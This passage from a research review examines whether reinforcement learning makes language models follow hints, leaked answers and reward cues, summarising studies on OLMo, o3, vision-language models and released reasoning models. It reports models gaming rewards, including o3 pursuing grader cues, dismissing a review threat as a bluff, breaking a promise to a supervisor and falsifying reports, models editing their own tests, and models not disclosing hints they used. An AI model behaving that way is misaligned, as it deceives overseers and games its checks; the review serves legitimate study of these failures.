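The always-hinted model was 4.8 points worse without a solution, as one would expect if copying had replaced some learning. During training, it soon earned high rewards with very short responses that only gave the answer from the hint.

The evidence is weaker for Phan and colleagues' other reading of the 20.4%, that this model relies on misleading solutions more than RGPO does. Shuffled solutions lowered accuracy by 13.2 points for the always-hinted model and 12.9 for RGPO, so almost all of RGPO's lead in the last column was already there without a solution. The always-hinted model did lose a somewhat larger share of its unaided accuracy, 39% against 34%.

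RGPO never updates the model on a prompt that contains a hint, so the trained model's sensitivity to shuffled solutions probably comes largely from the starting model. The same may be true of the always-hinted model. Testing the starting model in the same three conditions would show how much sensitivity each kind of training added. The prompt also gave the models permission to use the shuffled solution if it helped. Some of the drop in performance may come from distraction, which the test can't rule out because it didn't count how often a model adopted a particular wrong answer.

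### Naming a method or giving a step

In *A Survey on Hint-Based RLVR*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) contrast hints that contain part of a solution with hints that give higher-level guidance. In their view, a partial solution helps more directly with a hard problem but restricts what the model explores. General guidance allows more exploration but is harder to write and may not be enough for the hardest problems.

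The two versions of HiLL produced different hints for a problem about finding the path of the point where two moving lines cross. When low reliance on hints earned a reward, the hint was 18 words long and suggested expressing the crossing point in terms of a parameter and then eliminating the parameter. When reliance didn't affect the reward, the hint was 108 words long, defined the coordinates and specified which equations to set up. The model solved the problem in 13% of attempts with the short hint and 38% with the long one. Even so, training with the version of HiLL that produced shorter hints led to higher accuracy without hints.

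A short hint that sounds general can still give away the answer. Another of HiLL's low-reliance hints, for a problem about the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, described the length as "just above 25", when it is exactly 25. The hint included this number even though the hint writer's instructions prohibited specific numerical values.

Xia and colleagues found that introducing a hint with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you" made the model rely on it more, because the model began its responses by commenting on the hint. Such responses make little sense for the original prompt, which has no hint, so the researchers added the hint without any introduction.

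A broader comparison favours hints about how to approach a problem, though the training methods it compares also differ in other ways. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces HINT, which gives abstract guidance instead of partial answers. Phan and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-3B, tested on mathematics without hints, averaged 21.8% after training with HINT and 19.7% after training with GRPO. Three methods that reveal parts of a solution scored between 19.5% and 20.6%, but RGPO, which also reveals parts of a solution, scored 26.8%. How a method uses correct answers reached with hints may therefore matter as much as what the hints contain.

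Help doesn't have to include any of the solution. Phan and colleagues trained a model on a puzzle in which four numbers must combine to make 24. One version received solution steps from a computer program and scored 40.0%. The other received only comments on its failed attempts, for example that its expression came to 12 less than the target, and scored 36.7%. Every score in that comparison is a multiple of one thirtieth, so the two versions probably differed by a single test problem.

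### Which choices leave a model dependent

The worst choice is to put the answer in every training prompt and keep it there. Phan and colleagues isolated the effect of doing this in a simulation, using a simple program that could either work through a problem step by step or pick one of 100 possible answers directly. Their settings imply that the program initially solved between 23% and 63% of its easy problems. After training with the full solution always visible, it solved 1% of them without the solution, the same rate as guessing. It had stopped working through problems, much like the theoretical model that can only choose its strategy.

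Training on the original prompt doesn't prevent this if the hint contains the answer. In another version of the simulation, the program saw the full solution every time, but learned from its successes as though it hadn't. It then solved 71.2% of the hard training problems without help but only 1% of new ones, because it had memorised answers. Full RGPO, which revealed the solution only after failures, reached 99.5% on new hard problems. The simulation makes this easy, since the same few difficult steps recur in many problems and one success can make the rest solvable.

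Evidence from real language models also counts against training on the original prompt. When Liao and colleagues tried it with SAGE, average accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.5%. Their version used the ordinary reinforcement learning update, which also makes failed responses to the hinted prompt less likely on the original prompt. RGPO imitates only the successes and gives them a small weight, which may explain why it avoided the problem. But it also trains the model on flawed reasoning, because it accepts any response with the right answer. In one example that Phan and colleagues print, the model reaches 36 through an irrelevant argument about perfect numbers, and training then reinforces that argument.

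Keeping some prompts free of hints throughout training appears to help. Xie and colleagues got the best single-attempt accuracy on all three AIME exams by withholding the hint 75% of the time. Never withholding it gave worse results overall, even though the hints still got shorter during training. Agashe and colleagues saw a similar pattern on one puzzle. Accuracy was 31% when half the prompts had examples at the start, 26% when none did and 23% when all did. The small difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

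Leaving the hint in the prompt during the update is less harmful than it sounds if hints appear only after failure and don't give the answer. SAGE and HiLL both train this way, and both improved unaided accuracy more than GRPO did. They also need fewer hints as the model improves, so most of the training eventually happens without hints, as in ordinary use. Both groups tested the trained models only without hints, so their results don't show whether the models became more likely to follow a wrong hint. The hints came from correct reference solutions, so training gave the models little reason to learn to check them.

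## The same model before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers can give the same misleading prompts to successive checkpoints of several models that went through ordinary reinforcement learning and see how the responses changed during training. These comparisons come closest to the original question because, except in one set of runs with image captions, nobody deliberately put hints in the training data. However, they test responses to different things: a wrong answer, an unrelated task, a false description of an image, or information about what earns reward.

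### A wrong answer in the metadata

In July 2026, Dhoot published a case study of OLMo 3 at four checkpoints: after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RLVR. Dhoot tested each checkpoint on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and sampled 20 responses to each question. Each prompt contained a block of metadata with a success rate of 0.73 and a wrong answer to the question.

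The pretrained model gave the planted answer in about one response in ten. This follow rate is not corrected for how often the answer appears without the hint. It nearly doubled after supervised fine-tuning, then fell slightly after preference training and slightly again after RLVR, when it was the lowest of the four stages. Two slight falls would not normally bring a rate that had nearly doubled back below its starting level, so the decline from the peak is more secure than the claim that the final model follows hints less than the pretrained one.

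The change during RLVR itself could be due to chance. At a follow rate of about 15%, the difference between two checkpoints would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point if all the responses were independent, and about 5 percentage points if the 20 responses to each question always agreed. Dhoot compared the checkpoints question by question, which reduces the error somewhat. The result is fairly good evidence that RLVR did not greatly increase hint following in this model, but weak evidence that RLVR reduced it.

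Dhoot chose questions that the pretrained model could often answer. He ran each candidate four times without the hint and kept it if at least two answers were correct. If the model were guessing among ten options, a question would pass this filter only 5% of the time, so most of the questions were probably within the model's ability. The filter also removed the hardest questions, where a hint would help a model most.

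Later checkpoints were probably more accurate on the chosen questions unaided, which would lower the follow rate even if the hint had the same influence. A model that answers half the questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly over nine wrong options would give the planted answer 5.6% of the time without any hint. With 90% accuracy, it would do so only 1.1% of the time. So better accuracy could explain a few percentage points of the decline.

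In about half of the responses that Dhoot examined from the supervised checkpoint, the model worked out the correct answer, noticed that the metadata disagreed, and gave the planted answer anyway. Reasoning before answering generally helped the models catch the planted answer, but the checkpoint after preference training tended to use its reasoning to justify it.

The pretrained model is an awkward baseline because it can't reliably follow instructions. Dhoot gave it a different prompt, formatted as worked exam solutions with three examples. When it gave the planted answer, it often did so before any reasoning or after repeating the question at great length. The supervised checkpoint is also an awkward baseline because the reasoning version of OLMo 3 had by then imitated models already trained with reinforcement learning. Some of the peak in hint following could come from those models.

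Dhoot repeated the test with 60 questions from GPQA and 10 responses to each. The follow rate again peaked after supervised fine-tuning and declined through the two later stages, although the smaller sample made these results noisier.

### An unrelated task in the prompt

A comparison using OLMo 2, the previous generation of the same family, suggests the opposite. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested its 7-billion-parameter model immediately before and after RLVR in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*. They inserted an unrelated task into problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MMLU-Redux, a re-annotated subset of MMLU. They conclude that RLVR made the model more accurate on the original problems but less accurate when the prompt contained another task.

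The column headings in their results table contradict this conclusion and appear to have been swapped. The accuracies below, in per cent, follow their text and caption instead:

| Inserted task | MATH, before RLVR | MATH, after | MMLU-Redux, before RLVR | MMLU-Redux, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 32.5 | 49.3 | 49.6 |
| Arithmetic | 12.4 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 0.7 |
| Programming | 31.4 | 29.0 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
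| Symbols | 19.5 | 18.8 | 17.0 | 4.7 |
| Competition mathematics | 17.4 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| Logic | 13.8 | 9.6 | 6.3 | 0.9 |

If the printed headings are correct after all, the conclusion reverses, and RLVR made the model slightly worse on clean problems but more resistant to distraction.

The evidence is much stronger on MMLU-Redux than on MATH. MMLU-Redux has about 3,000 questions, so even the smallest difference with an inserted task, 2.2 points, is several times its standard error. If the MATH results come from the 500 problems that Zhang and colleagues used elsewhere, most of those differences are small enough to be due to chance, although all five are in the same direction. The gains on clean problems, 2.2 points on MATH and 0.3 on MMLU-Redux, could also be due to chance.

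Most of the weakness existed before RLVR, which at most made it somewhat worse. On MMLU-Redux, an inserted task lowered average accuracy by 40 points before RLVR and by 48 points after it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that RLVR encourages a model to keep writing, which also makes it persist with an irrelevant task. They didn't test this explanation. A model could also lose accuracy because it became more likely to carry out any request in the prompt. Neither explanation requires the model to have become more likely to accept a wrong answer as correct.

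### Misleading captions for models that see images

The OLMo comparisons used models that other researchers had trained. For *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the training themselves, so they could change the data and follow the effect from checkpoint to checkpoint. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), on about 47,000 questions about spatial relations and counting. A correctly formatted response earned a reward of 0.1, or 1 if its answer was also right.

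At each checkpoint, the researchers tested the model with ordinary questions and with questions that followed a false caption. For example, if the question was about which side of an object faces the camera, the caption named the wrong side. A model could reject the caption by looking at the image, much as a language model can reject a wrong answer by solving the problem.

Accuracy with false captions rose during training, even when the training data contained no captions, but it stayed well below accuracy on ordinary questions. Zhao and colleagues still conclude that this kind of training can erode robustness. Robustness can fall while accuracy with false captions rises if accuracy without the captions rises faster, because a false caption would then reduce accuracy by a larger amount.

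Training also made the models more certain of their answers, both with and without false captions. Greater certainty could help a model keep its answer without making it better at judging captions. Zhao and colleagues tested a related idea in five published models that other groups had trained from the same starting model, comparing questions on which a model resisted a false caption with questions on which it followed one. When one question of each kind is picked at random, the model's original confidence in the correct option was higher on the question where it resisted the caption in 64% to 73% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

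Those five models showed little evidence of better visual reasoning. On five benchmarks without misleading text, they beat the starting model in only 8 of 25 comparisons. On questions that required several steps of spatial reasoning, the starting model scored 61.2% and the five trained models scored between 50.2% and 58.3%.

Changing the training data had a clearer effect on the model's resistance to false captions. In one set of runs, Zhao and colleagues added a caption or the opening of a chain of thought to 40% of the spatial and counting questions. Half of these additions were correct and half were wrong, so the model couldn't earn the most reward by always trusting or always rejecting them. After this training, the model was nearly as accurate with false captions as without them. It improved less when its own response began with a wrong chain of thought, perhaps because it had a strong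 tendency to continue a response already begun.

Zhao and colleagues undid much of this benefit when they changed the reward to give credit only if the answer was correct and agreed with the model's reasoning. With the added captions and reasoning, this reward led the model to follow correct additions instead of learning to tell them from wrong ones. The theory of when following a hint increases reward may explain this. The stricter reward made it harder to succeed by working from the image, while a model that followed a correct caption still got full credit.

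Results also varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between training sets. A single run is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning makes vision-language models more or less resistant to misleading text.

### A cue about reward in o3's prompts

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a different kind of test, given to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. An instruction asks for one kind of number, odd or even, and a hint in the prompt indicates that the other kind will be rewarded. Neither choice requires real reasoning, so the task measures whether the model follows the instruction or the hint.

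The post compares the released o3 model with an early and a late checkpoint from the part of its training aimed at improving capabilities. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the other two under several wordings of the instruction. During training, the model became more likely to pursue fields called "score" or "grade", but it didn't pursue fields with names such as "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't simply copying whatever the extra field suggested.

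The late checkpoint also followed the hint even when the experimenters wrote it in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read. It decoded the program entirely in its written reasoning. It sometimes followed the hint even when the experimenters stated in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning if it did. In some responses, it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

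Resisting this cue differs from resisting a wrong answer because the cue may be true. If the model treats the cue as true, it must give up reward to obey the instruction, and RLVR provides no incentive to do that. But the model reasoned at length in these tests and often considered several interpretations of the prompt, so its choice doesn't establish that it was pursuing reward for its own sake.

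### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model may recognise an obvious conflict between an instruction and a reward cue as a test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) tried to avoid this by changing the model's beliefs before the test. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be a verifier or any other process that scores the model's responses.

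They wrote thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents that treated a chosen claim as fact, and fine-tuned the model on them. The documents described what the grader and other parties preferred, but never showed a model acting on those preferences. The test prompt then didn't need to mention a grader.

A single belief would give an ambiguous result. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts to use it, the model might be seeking reward, or it might assume that users like the style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each checkpoint on opposite pairs of beliefs. One copy learned that the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while OpenAI's leadership preferred ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

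grader gap = P(style | grader prefers it, leadership opposes it) − P(style | grader opposes it, leadership prefers it)

If the first copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both parties and negative for one that followed the leadership. Højmark and colleagues report the gap in log-odds for most comparisons, for the same reason Guo and colleagues used them to measure hints.

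They applied the method to four o3 checkpoints, using three coding styles and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader over each of the other three parties grew from the early to the late checkpoint. Gaps among the other three changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on some longer programming exercises.

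A test of honesty gave more striking numbers. To complete a coding task, the model needed access to a tool, and to get access it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool. Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of each checkpoint to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. These are the shares of responses in which the model broke its promise:

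| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap rose from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the gap arose mainly because documents that described honesty as what the grader wanted made the model much more honest. In a second test, in which the model could falsify a report, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

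### How far the belief results can be trusted

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or the company's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other tests, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. Changes in the gap are therefore probably more reliable than its absolute size.

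The method also detected a change in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained with RLVR on programming tasks. These models had learned to earn reward by editing the tests that checked their work. In gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on one coding style rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after. In Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it rose from 2 to 15. Because the models could edit the tests, these results don't show how RLVR with a sound verifier would affect the gap.

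Another possible explanation for the o3 result is that the late checkpoint remembered the documents better. Among the longest responses on ten of the tests, the share that mentioned the preferences in their reasoning rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. When Højmark and colleagues kept only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, the grader gap still rose. But on those ten tests, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses, so the comparison used a small and unusual sample.

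The reported uncertainty is also too small. Højmark and colleagues give a probability of nearly 100% that the average gap rose against every other party, but that calculation covers only chance differences between sampled responses. Each rate came from one fine-tuned copy, and repeating the fine-tuning might have given a somewhat different rate. When they repeated the fine-tuning five times for one setting on a smaller model, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. That small spread is reassuring, although the five runs shared most of their documents.

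In a simpler version of the experiment, Højmark and colleagues stated the preferences in the prompt and asked the model to consider them. Both o3 checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but the late one did not do so consistently more than the early one. With the preferences in the user's message, the gap between grader and user rose from 56 points in the early checkpoint to 69 in the late one, while the gap between grader and leadership went from 50 to 48. With the preferences in the developer's higher-priority instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

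Five other tests with cues in the prompt or working environment, including a version of the odd-or-even task, were also inconclusive. The early checkpoint sought the grader's approval more on two, the late one on two, and they tied on the fifth. Højmark and colleagues think the late checkpoint more often suspected it was being tested, which distorted its choices. It was also worse at following instructions in general. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers prefer the fine-tuning result partly because they expect reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking, which is the claim they set out to test.

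The prompt version is in one respect the closer test of how models use hints, because a hint also appears in the model's prompt. The fine-tuning version bears on why a model might use a hint. A model that aims to produce what its grader accepts might look for a leaked answer and use it, even if it could solve the problem. None of these experiments tested that directly.

### Whether the results conflict

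The results conflict less than they seem to, because a model needs different abilities to resist each kind of text. To reject a wrong answer, it must stick with its own solution, and RLVR can make its solutions more reliable. To ignore an inserted task, it must identify which request to follow. Typical mathematics problems don't train this ability, because each prompt contains only one task and the model earns reward by working on it. To ignore a true cue about reward, the model must follow an instruction even when doing so lowers its score.

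A single training run could therefore make a model better at rejecting wrong answers, worse at ignoring other tasks and more focused on its grader. OLMo 3 has already shown a smaller divergence of this kind between its sensitivity to incoherent methods and its sensitivity to fabricated statistics.

The OLMo 3 and o3 results partly conflict. A model could read an answer in the metadata as the answer the grader will accept. If RLVR generally taught models to pursue whatever their grader rewards, OLMo 3 might have followed that answer more after RLVR, but it didn't. Perhaps OLMo 3 did not connect the metadata with a grader, or had too little reinforcement learning to develop the habit. The toy task may also have exaggerated the difference, since o3 showed no consistent increase in the tests with stated preferences.

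Nobody has yet run all of these tests on the same checkpoints. OLMo 3 would be a good candidate because its checkpoints are public. Researchers could add a wrong answer, an unrelated task and a reward cue to the same questions, and measure each effect against the unaltered prompt.

### What else changed between checkpoints

Each before-and-after result comes from one model family or a few, and the increase in o3's grader gap comes from a single training run. The difference between OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 could therefore come from the models themselves as much as from the kind of misleading text. The amount of training also matters. In both OLMo models, RLVR came after supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which may already have settled how they treat added text. The o3 checkpoints cover a long stretch of reinforcement learning, so the model had more opportunity to change.

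The training data also changed the model, regardless of the algorithm. None of these studies compared RLVR with an equal amount of supervised training on the same problems, so they can't separate the effect of rewards from the effect of extra practice. Zhao and colleagues came closest to isolating the role of the data, and found that adding correct and wrong captions greatly improved resistance to false ones. Højmark and colleagues describe o3's training only as focused on capabilities. Programming tasks with visible tests might teach a model to think about its grader far more than mathematics problems would.

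OpenAI gave o3 safety training after the late checkpoint, and the released model followed the reward cue less often. That training may have removed the tendency to follow the cue, or taught the model to hide it in situations that look like tests. A low follow rate in a released model therefore doesn't rule out a higher one at the end of reinforcement learning.

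## How finished reasoning models respond to hints

Released reasoning models often give a wrong answer because the prompt suggested it. Tests of these models cover far more systems than the checkpoint comparisons do, including some that millions of people have used. But researchers run these tests only after all of a model's training, so the results measure how common hint following is and provide little evidence about what caused it.

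### Which hints change answers

Young gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond. When hints pointed to a wrong answer, MiniMax-M2.5 switched to it in 20.2% of runs on average, the lowest rate, and Qwen3.5-27B in 44.6%, the highest. Ability alone doesn't explain the range, because MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 both answered about 87% of the questions correctly without hints, but R1 switched about twice as often, in 41.2% of runs.

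Each kind of hint appeared in 5,976 runs. Dividing the number of switches by this total gives approximate rates across all 12 models:

| Hint for a wrong answer | Runs in which the model switched to it |
|---|---|
| Answer key obtained through unauthorised access | 54% |
| Note on what the automatic grader expects | 47% |
| Opinion of a Stanford professor | 34% |
| Answer-key tag in the metadata | 26% |
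| Claim that the model gave this answer before | 11% |
| Hinted answer moved to position A | 3% |

Young's text ranks the professor second, but these counts put the grader note ahead.

Chance could explain the lowest rates. The models averaged about 80% accuracy, so even if they had ignored the hints, they would have switched to the chosen wrong answer in at most about 6% of runs. That could account for the whole effect of position and up to about half the effect of the claimed earlier answer.

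The hints also differed in how strongly they encouraged the model to comply. The one about unauthorised access included an instruction to use the information, while the one about an earlier answer included a reminder to reason independently. This difference in instructions, rather than in the supposed source, may explain part of the gap between 54% and 11%.

### Right and wrong hints on medical questions

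Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested three closed models on 100 medical exam questions with five options each. They added one sentence to the prompt, stating that the correct answer was a particular option. These are the results in per cent, with a follow rate that is not corrected for how often the model gave the same wrong answer without the hint:

| Model | Accuracy, no hint | Accuracy, right hint | Accuracy, wrong hint | Follow rate, wrong hint |
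|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91 | 100 | 26 | 74 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 99 | 13 | 85 |

Correcting the follow rates would change them little, because the models made few errors without a hint. Right hints raised accuracy by 9 to 12 points, and wrong hints lowered it by 65 to 74. This doesn't mean that the models responded more readily to wrong hints, because accuracy was already high without hints and had little room to rise. With only 100 questions, the ranking of the three models is uncertain, but the drop in accuracy from wrong hints is far too large to be chance.

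These follow rates are much higher than most of Young's. Afolabi and colleagues presented the answer as a plain fact, without attributing it to a professor or database whose authority could be questioned. They also asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning. They accept that a model trained to follow instructions might be expected to follow such an explicit hint, but argue that safe medical use requires it to check the information it is given. A clinician who pastes in a mistaken diagnosis would want the model to flag the error.

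A subtler cue had little effect on the same models. Afolabi and colleagues showed them three solved examples in which the correct answer was always option B, followed by a question with a different correct option. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Together with Young's result for position A, this suggests that current models mostly respond to statements about the answer and seldom to its position among the options.

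### A professor, a friend and a dog

Guo and colleagues measured how the supposed source of a hint changes its effect. They added a sentence to MMLU questions saying that a professor, the user's friend or the user's dog thought the answer was a certain option, which could be right or wrong, and then asked what the model thought. They sampled 500 responses per question and condition from Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B, and 200 from SmolLM3-3B.

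On average, the professor's hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma. The dog's hint raised them by 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, and the friend's hint had nearly the same effect as the dog's.

In all three models, the average shift was about the same whether the suggested answer started out unlikely or likely. A shift of 2.40 raises an answer's probability from 10% to 55%, from 50% to 92%, or from 90% to 99%.

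The relative probabilities of the other options stayed roughly the same. If B was twice as likely as C without a hint, it was still about twice as likely when the hint was that the user's dog favoured A. The effect resembles adding a fixed weight to one option, even though the model wrote out its reasoning before each answer.

The shift varied widely around its average from question to question. For hints from the dog, the standard deviation across questions was about 1.2 in Qwen and 1.4 in Gemma. Much of this variation came from the question and the suggested answer, since question-answer pairs with a large shift for the dog usually had a large shift for the friend too. The correlation between the two shifts was between 0.78 and 0.89 in the three models. Predicting the effect of one source from responses to the other two gave between a quarter and just over a third of the error that came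 from assuming the same shift for every question.

Because of that regularity, when the suggested answer was wrong, Guo and colleagues could use Qwen's responses to ordinary hints to identify questions on which a source described as malicious would do more damage. A developer could use harmless hints in the same way to find a model's weak points.

### How much weight a hint deserves

Some response to a hint is rational, and Bayes' rule gives the right amount if the source's reliability is known. On a question with four options, a source that is right with probability r and otherwise guesses among the wrong options names X with probability r if X is right and (1 − r)/3 if it isn't. Its hint should therefore change the log-odds of X by

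log(3r / (1 − r))

The shift is zero at r = 0.25, where the source is no better than a random guess, and 1.95 at r = 0.7. Below 0.25 it is negative, because the source's choice is then evidence against that option.

By this standard, Qwen's average response to the dog would be appropriate for a source that is right 79% of the time, and its average response to the professor would be appropriate for a source that is right 94% of the time. The dog is an ambiguous case, though, because a user who reports a dog's opinion may be jokingly giving their own, which the model could reasonably give some weight.

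Guo and colleagues ran a cleaner test in which the prompt described an independent predictor and stated its accuracy. They used 200 pairs of questions and suggested answers for each model. These are some of the average log-odds shifts:

| Stated accuracy | Rational shift | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
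| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |

A predictor that was no better than chance still raised the average probability of the suggested answer from 49% to 85% in Qwen and from 49% to 72% in Gemma. Both models gave far too much weight to poor sources, but Gemma also gave too little weight to excellent ones. Gemma's response barely depended on the stated accuracy and was about right for a source that is correct a little over 60% of the time.

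The first row is the most striking, because if a predictor is never right, any answer it gives can be ruled out. Both models could use that information when the prompt stated it directly. When the prompt said a professor thought the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The models seem to have failed to infer "not X" from "always wrong".

The rational shift assumes that the model believes the description. A model might doubt it, since people seldom quote a predictor they know to be useless. Such doubt could explain some of the positive shift, but it explains the response to a "malicious actor trying to mislead you" less convincingly. That source still raised the log-odds by 0.44 in both models, multiplying the odds by about 1.5. Its effect was much smaller than the dog's, so the description did reduce the suggestion's influence. Some responses rejected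 the suggestion because of the stated intent, while others treated the suggestion as an instruction.

Warnings also helped only partly. When Guo and colleagues put the professor's or the dog's opinion in a mock retrieved web page, a warning not to trust the page reduced the shift by 1 to 2 units but left it well above zero. All these measurements come from models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Larger models may be better at weighing sources, although the medical results show that they can still adopt a wrong answer stated as fact.

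### False background text and step-by-step reasoning

A passage can also mislead a model without naming an answer. In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao and colleagues paired 6,828 science and language questions with short passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. One question asks which figure of speech appears in the remark that nobody goes to a restaurant any more because it's too crowded. The correct answer is paradox, but a misleading passage defines a paradox as a mere exaggeration.

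The two models they tested, Qwen3-8B and Tencent's Hunyuan-7B, can answer with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. These are their accuracies in per cent, using the first of the two passages of each kind where the prompt contained only one:

| Added text | Qwen, off | Qwen, on | Hunyuan, off | Hunyuan, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 96.2 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
| Helpful | 90.3 | 97.1 | 81.6 | 89.3 |
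| Irrelevant | 85.5 | 94.7 | 73.3 | 82.5 |
| Misleading | 76.2 | 79.9 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Two misleading | 74.9 | 77.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Helpful and misleading | 85.8 | 93.0 | 74.4 | 83.3 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the harm from misleading text, which is true of the drop in score. One misleading passage lowered Qwen's score by 16 points with reasoning on and 10 with it off. The log-odds of a correct answer also fell further with reasoning on, by 1.9 compared with 0.7, so the larger drop isn't just a result of starting from a higher score.

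But the models were usually still more accurate with reasoning than without it. With a misleading passage, Qwen scored 79.9% when it reasoned and 76.2% when it didn't. Reasoning lowered accuracy only for Hunyuan with two misleading passages, by about a point. Reasoning is therefore usually worth leaving on when misleading text is expected, though it will probably help much less than on clean questions.

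Adding a correct passage beside the misleading one restored most of the lost accuracy. Qwen's accuracy with reasoning rose from 79.9% to 93.0%, perhaps because the model could compare two conflicting definitions instead of relying on memory alone to reject the only text in the prompt. The prompts gave no reason to doubt the passages, so some errors may come from a model accepting a definition it thought the user was supplying.

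### How often models mention the hint

A person reading a model's reasoning could catch a copied answer if the model mentioned the hint. Estimates of how often this happens depend heavily on what counts as a mention. Young classified the responses that had switched to the hinted answer in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the written reasoning actually depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale phrases and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. The results are in per cent:

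| Hint | Judged to depend on the hint | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| Grader note | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Professor | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| All five | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of these cases the judge didn't think their reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A model might note the opinion and then argue for the same answer as if it had reached that answer independently. The figure for the earlier answer could also be low because many of those switches happened by chance, in which case the model had no influence to disclose.

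Rates also varied between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale by the stricter measure. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which introduced the six kinds of hint. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Users who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. By a keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of traces and no final answers. Young describes this gap as suppression, but the instructions required the final answer to be a single letter, which left no room to mention a hint.

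In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) reports that 11 models mentioned a hint in 20.7% of trials when the prompt simply asked them to think step by step. This figure isn't comparable with Young's 69.7%, because Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and so had no use of it to report. When Mehta asked afterwards whether the models had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta infers that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. However, the question prompted them to look for a hint, so a yes doesn't establish that they had noticed it earlier.

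Asking models in advance to report any hints raised the reporting rate to 100%, but they also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of control prompts that contained none. Mehta's keyword search counted any use of the word "hint" as a report, so a truthful remark that there was no hint could have counted as a false report. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 points and made models follow wrong hints more often.

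A model that mentions a hint may still follow it. In the medical test, Claude mentioned the incorrect hint in 51 of 100 explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini never did. Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time, whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. These were short explanations written for the user, so they don't show what the models' longer private reasoning contained.

A hint's influence may be harder to spot in a model's reasoning when the hint arrives through a tool than when it's in a user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models clues about a user's preferences, such as political views. Among answers that matched the preference, they measured how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. For every model, this rate was lower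 when the clue came from a tool than when identical text came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The rate was also lower when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history. The study tested preferences rather than leaked answers, but a coding agent would typically find a leaked answer in a file or a tool's output too.

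### Why these tests don't identify the cause

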